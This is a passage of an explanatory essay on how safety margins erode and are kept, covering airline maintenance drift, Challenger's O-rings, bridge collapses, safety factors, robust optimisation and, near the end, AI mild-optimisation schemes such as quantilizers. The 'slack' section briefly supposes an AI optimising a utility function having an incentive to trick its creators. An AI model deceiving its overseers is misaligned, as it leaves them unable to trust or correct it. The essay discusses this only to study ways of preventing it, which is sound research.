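After 1985 no single change lengthened the greasing interval by more than 60 per cent, yet by 1996 the interval was about eight times as long as originally advised. Dekker stresses that these changes broke no rules. Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators took part in the decisions, and the regulator agreed to the longer intervals between wear checks. Each extension saved time and money, which the airline could measure immediately. The loss of safety was much harder to measure, and since the aircraft kept landing safely, each new interval became the starting point for the next extension.

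An ordinary maintenance failure also contributed to the accident. The recovered screw showed no evidence of adequate greasing at the previous service, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. Drift isn't needed to explain a missed service, but it made missing one more dangerous. Under the original schedule, missing one greasing would have left the screw without fresh grease for at most 700 hours.

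The last wear check, in 1997, found 0.040 inches (1 mm) of play, the permitted maximum. This left no margin, and the rules did not make clear whether the part had to be replaced. After a second, more favourable measurement, the airline returned the aircraft to service. Mechanics did not have to record these measurements, so the airline had no series of readings from which to estimate how fast the thread was wearing.

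### How a warning becomes a margin

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls one part of this process the *normalisation of deviance*, an idea she developed by studying the *Challenger* accident. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, an article on patient safety, describes it as starting when staff report a near miss or an unreliable practice. If no harm follows, the practice continues, and eventually people regard it as normal.

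The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. According to Physics Today, two NASA engineers urged a redesign in 1977, four years before the first flight, because tests had shown that the joint opened under pressure, although the manufacturer had expected it to close. NASA rejected their judgement. On several later flights hot gas eroded the rings or leaked past them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

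On one shuttle flight, hot gas eroded an O-ring a third of the way through its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, and that the depth of erosion varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood. NASA therefore had no reliable way to predict the erosion on the next flight, and worse conditions could use up the whole margin in a single launch.

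*Challenger* launched at 36 °F (2 °C), 15 °F colder than any earlier flight. The commission found that the rings showed damage on only four of 21 launches at 61 °F or above, but on every launch below that temperature (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, opposed the launch. The company first advised against launching below 53 °F, but its managers then reversed the advice. The commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the recent problems with the rings, and that they would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts. So part of the cause was that information did not reach them, which is a different problem from learning the wrong lesson from success.

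The same process can weaken the safeguards around automated systems. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives a hypothetical example of software that guides aircraft on a runway. To get more aircraft through in good weather, an airport could let the software stay in control for longer before it disengages, or allow it to deviate further from the intended path. Either change breaks a requirement in the original safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe, so the safety case no longer accurately describes the system in use. But if nothing goes wrong, people may not see the change as a violation, and they may relax the limits further.

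### Five generations of bridges

Success can also mislead a whole profession. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* describes a 1977 study in which Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker examined 143 structural accidents and picked out a series of bridge collapses. In each case, engineers had built that type of bridge successfully for years before one failed in a way their usual calculations did not cover.

| Year | Bridge | Type | What the usual design method missed |
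|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Britain | Iron girder with ties | Sideways buckling of the cast-iron beams |
| 1879 | Tay, Britain | Truss | The force of the wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Buckling of compressed members |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Movement of the deck in the wind |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Buckling caused by small errors of shape and stresses from welding |

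According to Sibly and Walker, some factor that hardly mattered in the early, smaller bridges of each type determined whether the bridge stood once designers built longer or lighter ones. The box girders are another case of the imperfection-sensitive buckling that Thompson and Hunt warned about. Firth's *Learning from history* records that the two collapses of 1970 killed 39 people, at a time when engineers were building dozens of similar bridges.

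The engineer Henry Petroski recounts in American Scientist (2004) that the inspector who passed the Dee Bridge in 1846 disliked this form of construction but virtually admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. The bridge's span of almost 30 metres was one of the longest of its type. It collapsed in 1847, just after workers had added a load of gravel. Engineers had thought of the wrought-iron ties as a reserve of strength, but the ties put extra compression and bending into the beams.

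Suspension bridges show most clearly how a margin can disappear over several decades. Wind destroyed some early ones, beginning in 1818. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, reviewed these failures systematically and concluded that wind was the greatest danger to such bridges. He and his contemporaries stiffened their decks with trusses and extra cables. This worked so well that by the early twentieth century, in Sibly and Walker's view, designers probably no longer thought about failure in the wind. They came to regard Roebling's diagonal cables as redundant and left them out, and gradually dropped the stiffening trusses too. A lighter deck was cheaper and looked more elegant, and the standard calculations did not show that the extra weight was needed.

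The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had a main span of 2,800 feet (853 metres), 72 times its width. That ratio was more than twice that of the George Washington Bridge, which had opened nine years earlier. The Tacoma Narrows deck weighed less than 9 tonnes per metre, compared with about 46 tonnes for the George Washington. In November 1940, a few months after it opened, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in a wind of 42 miles (68 km) per hour. The investigators concluded that it met the accepted practice of its day. Other bridges had shown warning signs, including slight waves in the deck of the Golden Gate Bridge and potentially destructive swaying in the Thousand Islands Bridge. As with the shuttle's O-rings, these warning signs had not ended in failure, and they did not stop the Tacoma Narrows design.

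This explanation fits some bridges in the series better than others. Poor work explains much of the failures at the Tay Bridge and Quebec. None of the Tay Bridge's spans was longer than engineers of the time were used to, and its engineer had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that may have struck it. The president of the court of inquiry called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained". Quebec's main span was about 100 feet longer than any earlier cantilever, but the project was also in disorder, and the chief consulting engineer never visited the site. Tacoma Narrows is stronger evidence for the effect of past success, because its designer followed the accepted method, which was incomplete.

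### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

All these accounts begin with an accident and work backwards. Anyone who knows that a screw failed will look through the maintenance records for decisions about the screw, and each extension of a maintenance interval then looks like a step towards disaster. The records of an airline that extended an interval and never had an accident may look the same, but nobody investigates them. Some extensions are correct. A manufacturer's first recommendation for a new aircraft is partly a guess, and an airline that never revised such guesses would spend a lot of money on maintenance that doesn't improve safety.

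Dekker accepts part of this criticism. He writes that holes in a system's defences are easy to find "once the rubble is strewn before one's feet", and that insiders could not see them as holes beforehand. He uses this to argue against blaming individuals, but it also weakens the evidence for drift as a general law. To show that drift raises the accident rate, researchers would have to follow many organisations, record which reduce their margins, and compare how often they fail. None of the case studies above does this.

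Attempts to predict bridge failures from this pattern have had mixed results. The collapses came about 30 years apart, an interval that Sibly and Walker offered "as a point for discussion" and that may be a coincidence. In the early 1990s Petroski expected another major failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, because spans of that type were growing quickly. No completed cable-stayed bridge suffered a dramatic collapse. Instead he counted two new footbridges, in Paris and London, that were closed within days because they swayed so much under crowds. They fit Sibly and Walker's mechanism, since designers had never needed to consider the sideways push of people's steps. But neither bridge fell, and neither was the type he had named. Brady adds that Petroski excludes the Minneapolis motorway bridge that collapsed in 2007, because its cause was undersized connecting plates.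 Counting the footbridges but not this collapse makes the forecast hard to prove wrong.

Drift is also hard to measure as it happens. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) examines this problem in software systems, where many useful signals are shares of a total, such as how staff divide their effort. One share can rise only if another falls, so standard anomaly detection methods can flag a harmless trade-off as growing risk. The software also changes so often that a model of its normal behaviour may be out of date before a rare failure occurs.

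A different criticism is that some organisations do dangerous work for decades without drifting into disaster. *It's time to step it up* summarises "high reliability theory", which came from studies of such organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. According to the theory, their record is due to overlapping skills and responsibilities, time for training and testing, and opportunities for people with different perspectives to exchange information. Someone who measures only cost would see much of this as waste, since two people may be able to do a job that needs only one.

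These organisations are evidence against the claim that drift is inevitable. However, researchers chose them for their good records, so this evidence also suffers from selection bias. The 3/n rule helps separate the stronger cases from the weaker ones. If a control centre has handled ten million flights without a collision, the upper bound on its collision risk is three in ten million per flight, provided conditions have stayed the same. If a plant has run for 30 years without a major accident, the upper bound on its accident risk is one in ten per year, so it may have a wide margin or may have been lucky.

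In Rasmussen's model, organisations can keep their safety margins. Safety campaigns, for example, can counter the pressure to cut costs, but in his view they work only while they continue. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to make a similar point, that migration towards higher risk is predictable and that designers can prevent it or operators can detect it early.

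### When failures restore a margin

Engineers often restore margins after a failure. When the Tay Bridge fell, its engineer lost the commission to bridge the Firth of Forth, and his successors built a massive cantilever there that was meant to look immovable. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was rebuilt with stiffening trusses. But the Open University's *Tay Bridge disaster* notes that designers could not sustain over-design like the Forth bridge's for long and gradually reduced their margins.

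A simple calculation shows how much protection this kind of learning gives. Suppose the drone company adds a distance u to its flights after each safe landing and cuts them by a distance d after each crash. Over a long period the increases and the cuts must balance, because the distance cannot keep rising or falling for ever. If p is the long-run crash rate, then

(1 − p) · u = p · d, so p = u / (u + d)

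With u = 10 metres and d = 5 km, the company crashes one drone in about 500. This rate depends only on how the company reacts. If it buys more consistent batteries, it has fewer crashes for a while, flies further as a result, and returns to one crash in 500. Rasmussen warns of the same effect. If a safety improvement only widens the margin, he writes, people's adaptation will very likely cancel it out.

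The company must also recognise what caused a crash. If it blames nine crashes in ten on bad luck, it makes the cut after only one crash in ten, and the long-run crash rate rises to about one in 50 flights. Even if it made a 5 km cut after every crash, it could add only 5 centimetres after each safe flight to hold the rate at one in 100,000.

The correction comes sooner when trials are more frequent. A company with 100 drone flights a day reaches 500 flights in five days. The shuttle made 24 flights in its first five years or so, and at that pace 500 flights would have taken about a century. Bridge failures came a generation apart, long enough for the designers who remembered the last one to retire.

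Animal skeletons have kept their margins under much more favourable conditions. In running and jumping mammals, leg bones are typically about two to four times as strong as the highest loads of normal activity require. Biologists, like engineers, call this ratio a safety factor. A thinner bone would take less energy to grow and carry, so premise 1 holds for bones. But an animal that breaks a leg in the wild often leaves fewer offspring, so natural selection depends on fractures as well as savings in weight, and premise 2 fails. The zoologist R. McNeill Alexander explained bone strength as a balance between the harm from fractures and the burden of growing and carrying heavier bones. Selection stops thinning the bone while some margin remains, as a drone company would stop reducing its margins if its objective included crashes. Some risk remains, and healed fractures are common in wild gibbon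 skeletons.

Natural selection can do this because it works across huge numbers of animals over many generations, under broadly similar loads, and continues even as individuals die. An airline or a space agency has far fewer trials and cannot accept losses as its normal way of learning. Bone also adapts within an animal's lifetime. It responds to strain, so it can thicken under heavy use long before anything breaks, but it also thins when that use stops. Astronauts lose bone in weightlessness, where their skeletons carry little load, and then need the lost strength when they return to Earth.

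Organisations can also respond to a measured margin before anything fails. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, argue that companies should compare their actual level of safety with an explicit target. For every crash on 85 km flights, the drone lands about 16 times with 5 km of range or less remaining. If the company shortens its flights by 5 km after each of these close calls as well as after each crash, and still adds 10 metres after every other flight, the crash rate falls below one in 10,000, provided that the true ranges follow the bell curve. Flights are then about 5 km shorter on average.

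This approach depends on measuring the right thing. Dekker doubts that incident reports can give enough warning in very safe industries, because staff do not report what they consider normal. Mechanics at Alaska Airlines were used to greasing the screw at night, from a raised platform, through openings barely large enough for one hand, and saw no reason to report it. But they were already measuring the play in the thread. A written record of those readings over time would have shown the margin shrinking while the aircraft was still landing safely.

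## Holding back on purpose as an allowance for ignorance

A company that shortens its drone flights after each crash learns how much margin it needs by losing drones. Bridge builders and satellite makers cannot rely on failures to teach them this, so they choose a margin in advance. The usual argument for doing so is that designers know their knowledge is incomplete. They cannot predict which load, flaw or mistake will surprise them, but they expect one and leave room for it.

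### Safety factors

Engineers often leave this room by using a *safety factor*. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) describes it as the ratio between the highest load that does not cause a particular type of failure and the load actually applied. A safety margin is a difference instead of a ratio, such as the minimum distance that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft. Numerical safety factors seem to date from the second half of the nineteenth century. In the 1860s, for example, the German railway engineer Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

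Suppose a steel rod holds up part of a footbridge, and the designer expects it to carry at most 100 kN. The steel starts to stretch permanently at 250 newtons per square millimetre, so a cross-section of 400 mm² would be just enough. The designer applies a safety factor of 2 and specifies 800 mm², which can carry 200 kN. Then several things go wrong, one after another.

| What goes wrong | Strength of the rod | Load |
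|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 kN | 100 kN |
| The crowd is 20% heavier than expected | 200 kN | 120 kN |
| The steel is 10% weaker than specified | 180 kN | 120 kN |
| The theory overstated the strength, and the rod holds 10% less | 162 kN | 120 kN |
| Corrosion that nobody had considered removes a quarter of the metal | 121.5 kN | 120 kN |

The rod only just holds, and a 400 mm² rod would have failed as soon as the heavier crowd arrived. The four problems correspond to four of the five sources of failure Hansson lists: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials, imperfect theory and unknown failure mechanisms. The designer did not have to predict any of them. But the safety factor covered the corrosion only because corrosion weakens the rod itself. If the rod's anchor had pulled out of the concrete, a thicker rod would not have helped. Designers therefore use separate factors for different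 types of failure, such as permanent stretching and fatigue.

Hansson's fifth source is human error, and engineers disagree about whether safety factors cover it. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* argues that human error causes by far the largest share of structural failures, and that safety factors by their nature do not cover it. For the rod, whether the margin is enough depends on the size of the mistake. If someone writes 700 mm² on the drawing instead of 800, the rod can still carry 175 kN. If they write 80, it can carry only 20 kN, and the bridge will fail unless a check of the drawing catches the mistake.

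### Slack in time and capacity

People also keep spare time, money and capacity without knowing what they will need them for. The essay that introduced "slack" to writers on AI alignment argues that someone with such reserves can turn down a bad deal and wait for a better one. It also describes how people lose their slack. Each new expense seems affordable because it doesn't break any limit, so they keep adding expenses until the limits constrain them.

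*Efficiency trades off against resiliency*, a post on the software blog Made of Bugs, applies a similar argument to computer servers. A server that is busy all the time wastes no capacity, but it cannot absorb a sudden burst of traffic. Covering for a failed server also requires idle capacity. If two servers share the work and either must be able to take over from the other, neither can be more than 50 per cent busy. With five, each can be up to 80 per cent busy.

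Idle capacity can be useful even when nothing unexpected happens. In a simple textbook queue, where requests arrive at random, the average time to complete a request is s/(1 − u), where s is the average time the server spends on one request and u is the share of time it is busy. At 80 per cent this is 5s, and at 95 per cent it is 20s. The busier server completes 19 per cent more work, but each request takes four times as long on average. Optimising a model that included waiting time would therefore leave some capacity idle, even without an allowance for ignorance. Made of Bugs concedes that useful reserves and waste look alike until someone examines the system closely, and that extreme efficiency is sometimes the right goal.

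*Aligned AI Needs Slack*, a short forum post that describes itself as half-baked, applies the idea to AI. It argues that a system with a utility function has no slack because it optimises one thing to the exclusion of everything else. A system indifferent between many states of the world might accept some that are good for people, and would have no incentive to trick its creators.

One reply describes an AI that gives every possible world a utility of 3. It has no incentive either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. In the drone example, suppose the planner treats every flight from 60 to 100 km as equally good, and the true range again varies around 100 km with a standard deviation of 5 km. If the planner breaks ties by choosing the shortest flight, the drone practically never crashes. If it chooses at random, the drone crashes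 on about 5 per cent of flights, and if it chooses the longest, on 50 per cent.

In another reply, a commenter points out that people with a lot of slack can still be extremely ambitious, and that an AI might use its freedom for goals nobody wants. The post's author answered that the AI's impact could be high, as long as the range of acceptable outcomes was broad enough to remove its incentive to deceive. That explains why the AI might not fight its creators over the last few units of utility. But it doesn't explain which acceptable outcome the AI would choose, so slack in the objective allows a safety margin without ensuring one.

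### Three places to hold a margin

A designer who wants a margin can put it in a limit, in the objective or in the search. Different events then threaten it.

A written limit of 85 km keeps 15 km of real margin however hard the planner searches. But people can still give up that margin. Each kilometre added to the limit gains one unit (the limit's shadow price), so managers always have a reason to renegotiate it, as airlines did with their maintenance intervals.

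A limit also fails if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose it counts only kilometres flown with a parcel on board, while the objective rewards every kilometre. The planner can then add 15 km of empty flight without breaking the limit, which brings the drone's total distance back to 100 km.

A more accurate model can also remove a safety margin if the margin came from the old model's pessimistic assumptions, as nuclear operators found when they adopted more realistic calculations. *Hidden safety in structural design codes* (Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub, 2022) estimates this effect for wind loads under the Eurocode, the European building standard. The Eurocode's formulas overestimate these loads on average, which makes buildings stronger than the official safety factors alone would. In the paper's calculations, switching to more accurate models that use on-site wind data and wind-tunnel tests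 reduced the strength required by the code to 62 per cent of its old value on average and raised the annual probability of failure to 4.22 times its old value.

Multiplying the wind safety factor by a further 1.20 restored the old probability of failure. The required strength still averaged only 70 per cent of its old value, because with the better models, strength went where buildings needed it. These figures depend on assumptions about how wrong each model is, but they suggest that engineers can use a more accurate model and keep the old level of safety, provided they replace the margin it removes.

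#### A price on crashes

The operator can instead leave the limit at 100 km and put the margin in the objective, by charging the planner for crashes. Suppose a crash costs 1,000 units. For a flight of x km, the expected value is

V(x) = x − 1,000 · Φ((x − 100)/5)

where Φ gives the probability that a normally distributed range falls short of x. The best distance follows in four steps.

1. One more kilometre earns 1 unit.
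2. Let z = (100 − x)/5 be the buffer in standard deviations. One more kilometre raises the probability of a crash by about φ(z)/5, where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve. The expected cost is 1,000 · φ(z)/5 = 200 · φ(z).
3. At the best distance, the gain equals the cost, so φ(z) = 0.005 and z = 2.96.
4. The buffer is 2.96 × 5 = 14.8 km. The drone flies 85.2 km and crashes on 0.15 per cent of flights.

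For a standard deviation σ and a crash cost of C, measured in kilometres of pay, the same steps give

buffer = σ · √(2 · ln(C / (σ√(2π))))

The crash cost appears inside a logarithm, so it has little effect on the buffer. Doubling the crash cost adds only 1.1 km, while doubling σ adds about 12 km. A company that wants the right buffer should therefore focus on measuring the variation in range rather than the exact cost of a crash.

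Unlike a fixed limit, a price lets the company use some of its margin when a flight is especially valuable. The disadvantage is that the margin depends on everything else in the objective. If customers pay ten times as much per kilometre, the best flight length becomes 89.8 km and the crash rate rises to 2.1 per cent. The margin shrinks gradually because each extra kilometre adds more risk than the last. A penalty that is the same for every kilometre can fail all at once, as it did when the drone's penalty was 0.9 units instead of 1.1.

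#### A weaker search

A dispatcher who picks the longest of four random distances up to 100 km leaves 20 km unused on average. This margin shrinks if the company buys better search software. It can also shrink by accident. If ten dispatchers each find four options and the company always flies the longest of the 40, flights average 97.6 km, even though no dispatcher has become better at searching. The next section covers methods AI researchers have designed to weaken the search on purpose.

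| Where the margin is | Distance now | If pay per km rises tenfold | If the search becomes exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit of 85 km | 85 km | 85 km | 85 km |
| A price on crashes | 85.2 km | 89.8 km | 85.2 km |
| A search of four random options | 80 km on average | 80 km on average | 100 km |

The limit does best here, but only if nobody changes it. If pay rises tenfold, the limit's shadow price (the gain from raising it by one kilometre) rises to ten units, so there is more pressure to raise it.

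### Is a margin just a better model?

The planner with a penalty for crashes had no separate safety margin. Its 14.8 km came from ordinary optimisation of a model that included the variation in range and the crash penalty. So perhaps a margin is only a crude substitute for a better model, and someone who has the better model should optimise it fully. Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues (2021) lean towards this view in *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization*. They call adding margins after optimisation "at best an imprecise recognition of risk" and say it makes designs overly conservative.

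If the company's model is right, this objection succeeds, because any distance other than 85.2 km has a lower expected value. But suppose the company wrongly believes that the standard deviation is 2 km. Step 3 then gives φ(z) = 0.002 and z = 3.25, so the buffer is only 6.5 km.

| Standard deviation in the model | True standard deviation | Distance | Expected value in the model | True expected value | True crash rate |
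|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 5 km | 85.2 km | 83.7 | 83.7 | 0.15% |
| 2 km | 5 km | 93.5 km | 92.9 | −3.0 | 9.6% |
| 2 km | 2 km | 93.5 km | 92.9 | 92.9 | 0.06% |
| 5 km | 2 km | 85.2 km | 83.7 | 85.2 | practically 0% |

The planner with the wrong figure accounts for the full cost of a crash and expects one crash in about 1,800 flights, but the actual rate is one in ten. Underestimating the variation costs the company about 87 units per flight, while overestimating it costs about 8. This difference is a good reason to err towards a larger buffer.

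A Bayesian would reply that the company should include its uncertainty about the standard deviation in the model. If it gives 2 km and 5 km equal probability, the best flight is 86.4 km, almost as short as if it were sure of 5 km. Even if it gives 5 km only a one-in-ten probability, the best flight is 89.8 km. So anyone who includes their uncertainty when maximising expected value will already leave a generous margin, and needs no special rule about holding back.

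Hansson replies that some errors lie outside the calculation. He finds it hard to see how a calculation could correct accurately for the possibility that it is wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to an analysis, the chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved, money that could save far more lives elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the error could be disastrous.

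But the Bayesian can also justify keeping the lifeboats. Suppose the analysis gives one sinking in a billion voyages. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis is flawed, and a flawed design sinks once in 10,000 voyages, the overall chance of sinking is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the original estimate, so the cost of the lifeboats falls to about 1 million dollars per life saved. However, the decision depends on the 1 per cent and the one in 10,000, and neither figure came from the original analysis.

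Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Dependency Between Optimal Redundancy and Optimal Inspection of Structural Systems* that well-built and well-maintained structures usually fail because of an abnormal load, an unknown failure mode or a gross error, rather than because a rare high load meets a weak part. They represent all these causes by one "latent hazard rate", the yearly rate at which something removes a supporting element, and then minimise the total expected cost of building, inspection and failure. When the material was brittle, a higher hazard rate made it worthwhile to have more elements and to inspect them more often. They tried rates from 0.001 to 0.1 a year and did not claim to know which was right.

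How much such a number matters depends on the case. Suppose there is a probability q that something the drone company has never thought of leaves the battery with a range between 60 and 100 km, with every value equally likely. Each kilometre above 60 then adds an expected loss of 1,000 · q/40, or 25q units, to the loss already in the model.

| Probability of the unknown cause (q) | Best distance |
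|---|---|
| 0% | 85.2 km |
| 1% | 84.7 km |
| 3% | 83.1 km |
| 5% | 60 km |

If q is 3 per cent or less, the unknown cause hardly changes the plan. If q is above 4 per cent, the loss from this cause alone is more than the 1 unit that each extra kilometre earns, so the drone should stop at 60 km. A company with hundreds of flights could find out whether q is above or below 4 per cent. A record as short as the space shuttle's 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last launch would be little help, because the chance of 24 flights without such an event is 48 per cent if q is 3 per cent and 29 per cent if q is 5 per cent.

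Almost any margin is optimal for some value of q or σ. In that sense a margin is optimisation with a better model, but this does not help a designer choose the value. Building codes base their margins largely on experience. Teichgräber and colleagues explain that the people who write a new code usually aim for the average reliability of existing structures, assuming that society accepts it. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and judge how well a safety measure works, while safety factors deal with dangers that have no meaningful probability.

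Hansson's argument sets no limit on how much safety margin to add. Any calculation may be wrong, so the same reasoning would support a second set of lifeboats and then a third. At some point the designer has to weigh the benefit of more margin against its drawbacks.

### What a margin costs

*Robust optimisation* makes this cost explicit. The designer chooses an *uncertainty set* U, which contains all the values the data might take, and looks for the best plan that works for every one of them. For a linear program this means

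minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b for every (A, b) in U

where x is the plan, c holds the costs, and A and b hold the uncertain data. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, designed the method for limits that a plan must never break, and it does not need probabilities. If the drone's range could be anything from 85 to 115 km, the robust plan is simply to fly 85 km.

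When many numbers are uncertain, how much performance a plan gives up for safety depends on whether they can all be bad at once. Soyster's earlier method set every number to its worst value, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call extremely conservative. They prefer to plan for a rounded set of possible values (an ellipsoid), which leaves out the most extreme combinations. The loss can still be prohibitive. They give a small example in which every possible version of the data has a solution, but no single plan works for all of them.

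The loss from holding back is usually called the price of robustness, after a 2004 paper of that title by Bertsimas and Sim. In their method, the designer chooses a number Γ for each limit, and the plan must stay within that limit even if any Γ of the uncertain numbers take their worst values together. Suppose a drone with 100 units of charge flies a route of many short legs. Each leg normally uses 1 unit, but may use up to 10 per cent more or less. A route of n legs is acceptable if n + 0.1Γ ≤ 100. If the variations are independent and symmetric, the chance of running out of charge on such a route is at most e^(−Γ²/2n).

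| Legs assumed to be at their worst (Γ) | Legs flown | Upper bound on the chance of running out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98 | 13% |
| 30 | 97 | 1% |
| 40 | 96 | 0.02% |
| All of them | 90 | 0% |

Giving up 4 of the 100 legs in the plan without a buffer makes the route very safe, while protecting against every possible case means giving up another 6. This is why robust plans can sacrifice little performance, as in the NETLIB problems, where protection worsened the result by less than 1 per cent. But keeping those 6 legs safely depends on the charge used on each leg varying independently. If cold weather makes every leg use 10 per cent more charge, the 96-leg route needs 105.6 units and the drone crashes, so only the 90-leg route is safe.

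Another approach, *reliability-based design*, sets a maximum probability of failure and optimises within it. Chaudhuri and colleagues object that this treats a load slightly above a structure's strength the same as one far above it, and that the true threshold is uncertain. They recommend measures such as the *superquantile*, which is the average of the worst outcomes. For the drone, a rule that allows a 5 per cent chance of running out permits flights of up to 91.8 km, while a rule based on the average of the worst 5 per cent of ranges permits up to 89.7 km. With the heavier-tailed distribution used earlier and the same standard deviation, extreme shortfalls are more common, yet the limit under the probability rule rises to 93.2 km, while the limit under the superquantile rule falls to 88.8 km.

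#### A pair of satellites

*Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (Sapin, Cousin and colleagues, 2026) compares simple margins with reliability-based design for two telecommunications satellites that share a rocket. Each satellite uses electric thrusters to reach its final orbit and stay there. The researchers maximised the working life of one satellite within several limits, including the time it could take to reach orbit and the amount of propellant its tank could hold.

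The ordinary optimum gave a life of 20.43 years and met both limits exactly. When the researchers let 18 quantities vary, including thruster efficiency and the measurement of remaining propellant, the design broke each limit about half the time. They tried to fix this by tightening both limits by one, two or three standard deviations, and compared the results with a design optimised directly for reliability.

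| Method | Chance of exceeding the journey time | Chance of exceeding the propellant limit | Working life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 50.45% | 50.30% | 20.43 years |
| Margin of 1 standard deviation | 17.70% | 16.39% | 20.08 years |
| Margin of 2 standard deviations | 1.46% | 1.89% | 19.74 years |
| Margin of 3 standard deviations | 0.00% | 0.01% | 19.41 years |
| Optimised for reliability | 0.00% | 0.26% | 20.09 years |

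The smallest margin shortened working life by about four months and still left a chance of roughly one in six of breaking each limit. The reliability-based design lost about the same amount of time and almost never broke either limit. Sapin and colleagues conclude that the margins worsened the result unnecessarily and did not guarantee reliability in advance. In their view, only the margin of three standard deviations was as reliable as the reliability-based design, and it shortened working life by eight months more. However, each step of the search took about 100 times as long with the reliability-based method.

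The reliability-based design's advantage may be smaller than it looks. Its 0.26 per cent chance of exceeding the propellant limit puts it about 2.8 standard deviations from that limit, and it was even further from the limit on journey time. If the spread is similar for all the designs, it also satisfies the margins of two standard deviations, so a good search with those margins should have found a life of at least 20.09 years, not 19.74. Either the spread is much smaller for the reliability-based design, or the search with margins stopped at a poor solution. The study does not discuss these possibilities, so the search, rather than the margins, may account for some of the lost working life.

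All the probabilities also assume that the 18 quantities follow normal distributions with the spreads the researchers gave them. If the real spread in propellant use were twice as large, the reliability-based design's chance of exceeding that limit would rise from 0.26 to about 8 per cent. Like the drone planner that assumed 2 km instead of 5, the method removes margin that is unnecessary under its assumptions, so a satellite maker needs to be confident about the spreads to rely on it.

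## Ways to limit how hard an AI system optimises

A dispatcher who compares only four routes leaves the drone with unused range, but the company loses that margin when it buys better software. AI researchers have looked for limits that would still hold after such an upgrade. Some of these limits keep the system close to behaviour that people already trust, and others stop it once a result is good enough.

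### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. It works in four steps.

1. Choose a *base distribution* γ, which gives each action a probability, such as how often a competent person would take it.
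2. Rank the actions by the proxy.
3. Keep the best actions that together make up a fraction q of γ.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

With q = 1 the system simply copies the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action that γ contains.

Let c(a) be the hidden harm of action a, which is zero or more and which the proxy leaves out. Keeping a fraction q of the distribution and rescaling it multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q. If P(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, and so

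Σ P(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the harm of copying the base distribution. With q = 0.01, the factor is 100. If competent people lose a drone once in a million flights, the quantilizer loses one at most once in 10,000 flights. The bound holds for every possible c, so nobody has to know what the harm is.

No other method gets a higher proxy score with the same guarantee. If a method gave some action a probability above γ(a)/q, a harm that came only from that action would exceed the bound. So every method with this guarantee must keep each action's probability at or below γ(a)/q, and the best score within that limit comes from giving the maximum probability to the top-ranked actions first.

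Suppose the drone company's pilots choose distances that average 75 km with a standard deviation of 5 km. The true range again varies around 100 km with a standard deviation of 5 km, and a crash counts as a loss of 1,000 units. The quantilizer ranks flights by distance alone.

| Method | Average distance | Crash rate | Guaranteed maximum crash rate | True value per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the pilots (q = 1) | 75 km | 0.02% | 0.02% | 74.8 |
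| q = 0.1 | 83.8 km | 0.20% | 0.20% | 81.8 |
| q = 0.01 | 88.3 km | 1.4% | 2.0% | 74.4 |
| Fly the full 100 km | 100 km | 50% | None | −400 |

With q = 0.1 the company gains 7 units per flight, although its planner has no information about crashes. It loses that gain with q = 0.01. The best q depends on the hidden harm, which the company may not know. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post, adds that copying is best when most actions have similar proxy scores, because a smaller q then adds risk and hardly raises the score.

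The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If the pilots crashed on one flight in 50, the limit on the crash rate for q = 0.01 would be 200 per cent, which guarantees nothing. Taylor found another problem when ordinary actions tend to have very large effects, both good and bad. Suppose each action causes an average of 50 units of hidden harm and 50 units of hidden benefit. Copying people then does no net harm on average, but with q = 0.01 the average harm could rise to 5,000 units and the benefit could fall to zero.

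A developer can get the same cap by drawing 100 plans from the base distribution and using the best one. The chosen plan must be one of the 100 draws, so no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely. But this sampling will almost never find a plan that people would produce once in a trillion attempts, and a system that searches for such a plan directly needs some other way to stay within the cap. In a newsletter reply to a reader, a writer for the research organisation Forethought says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

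#### Many choices in a row

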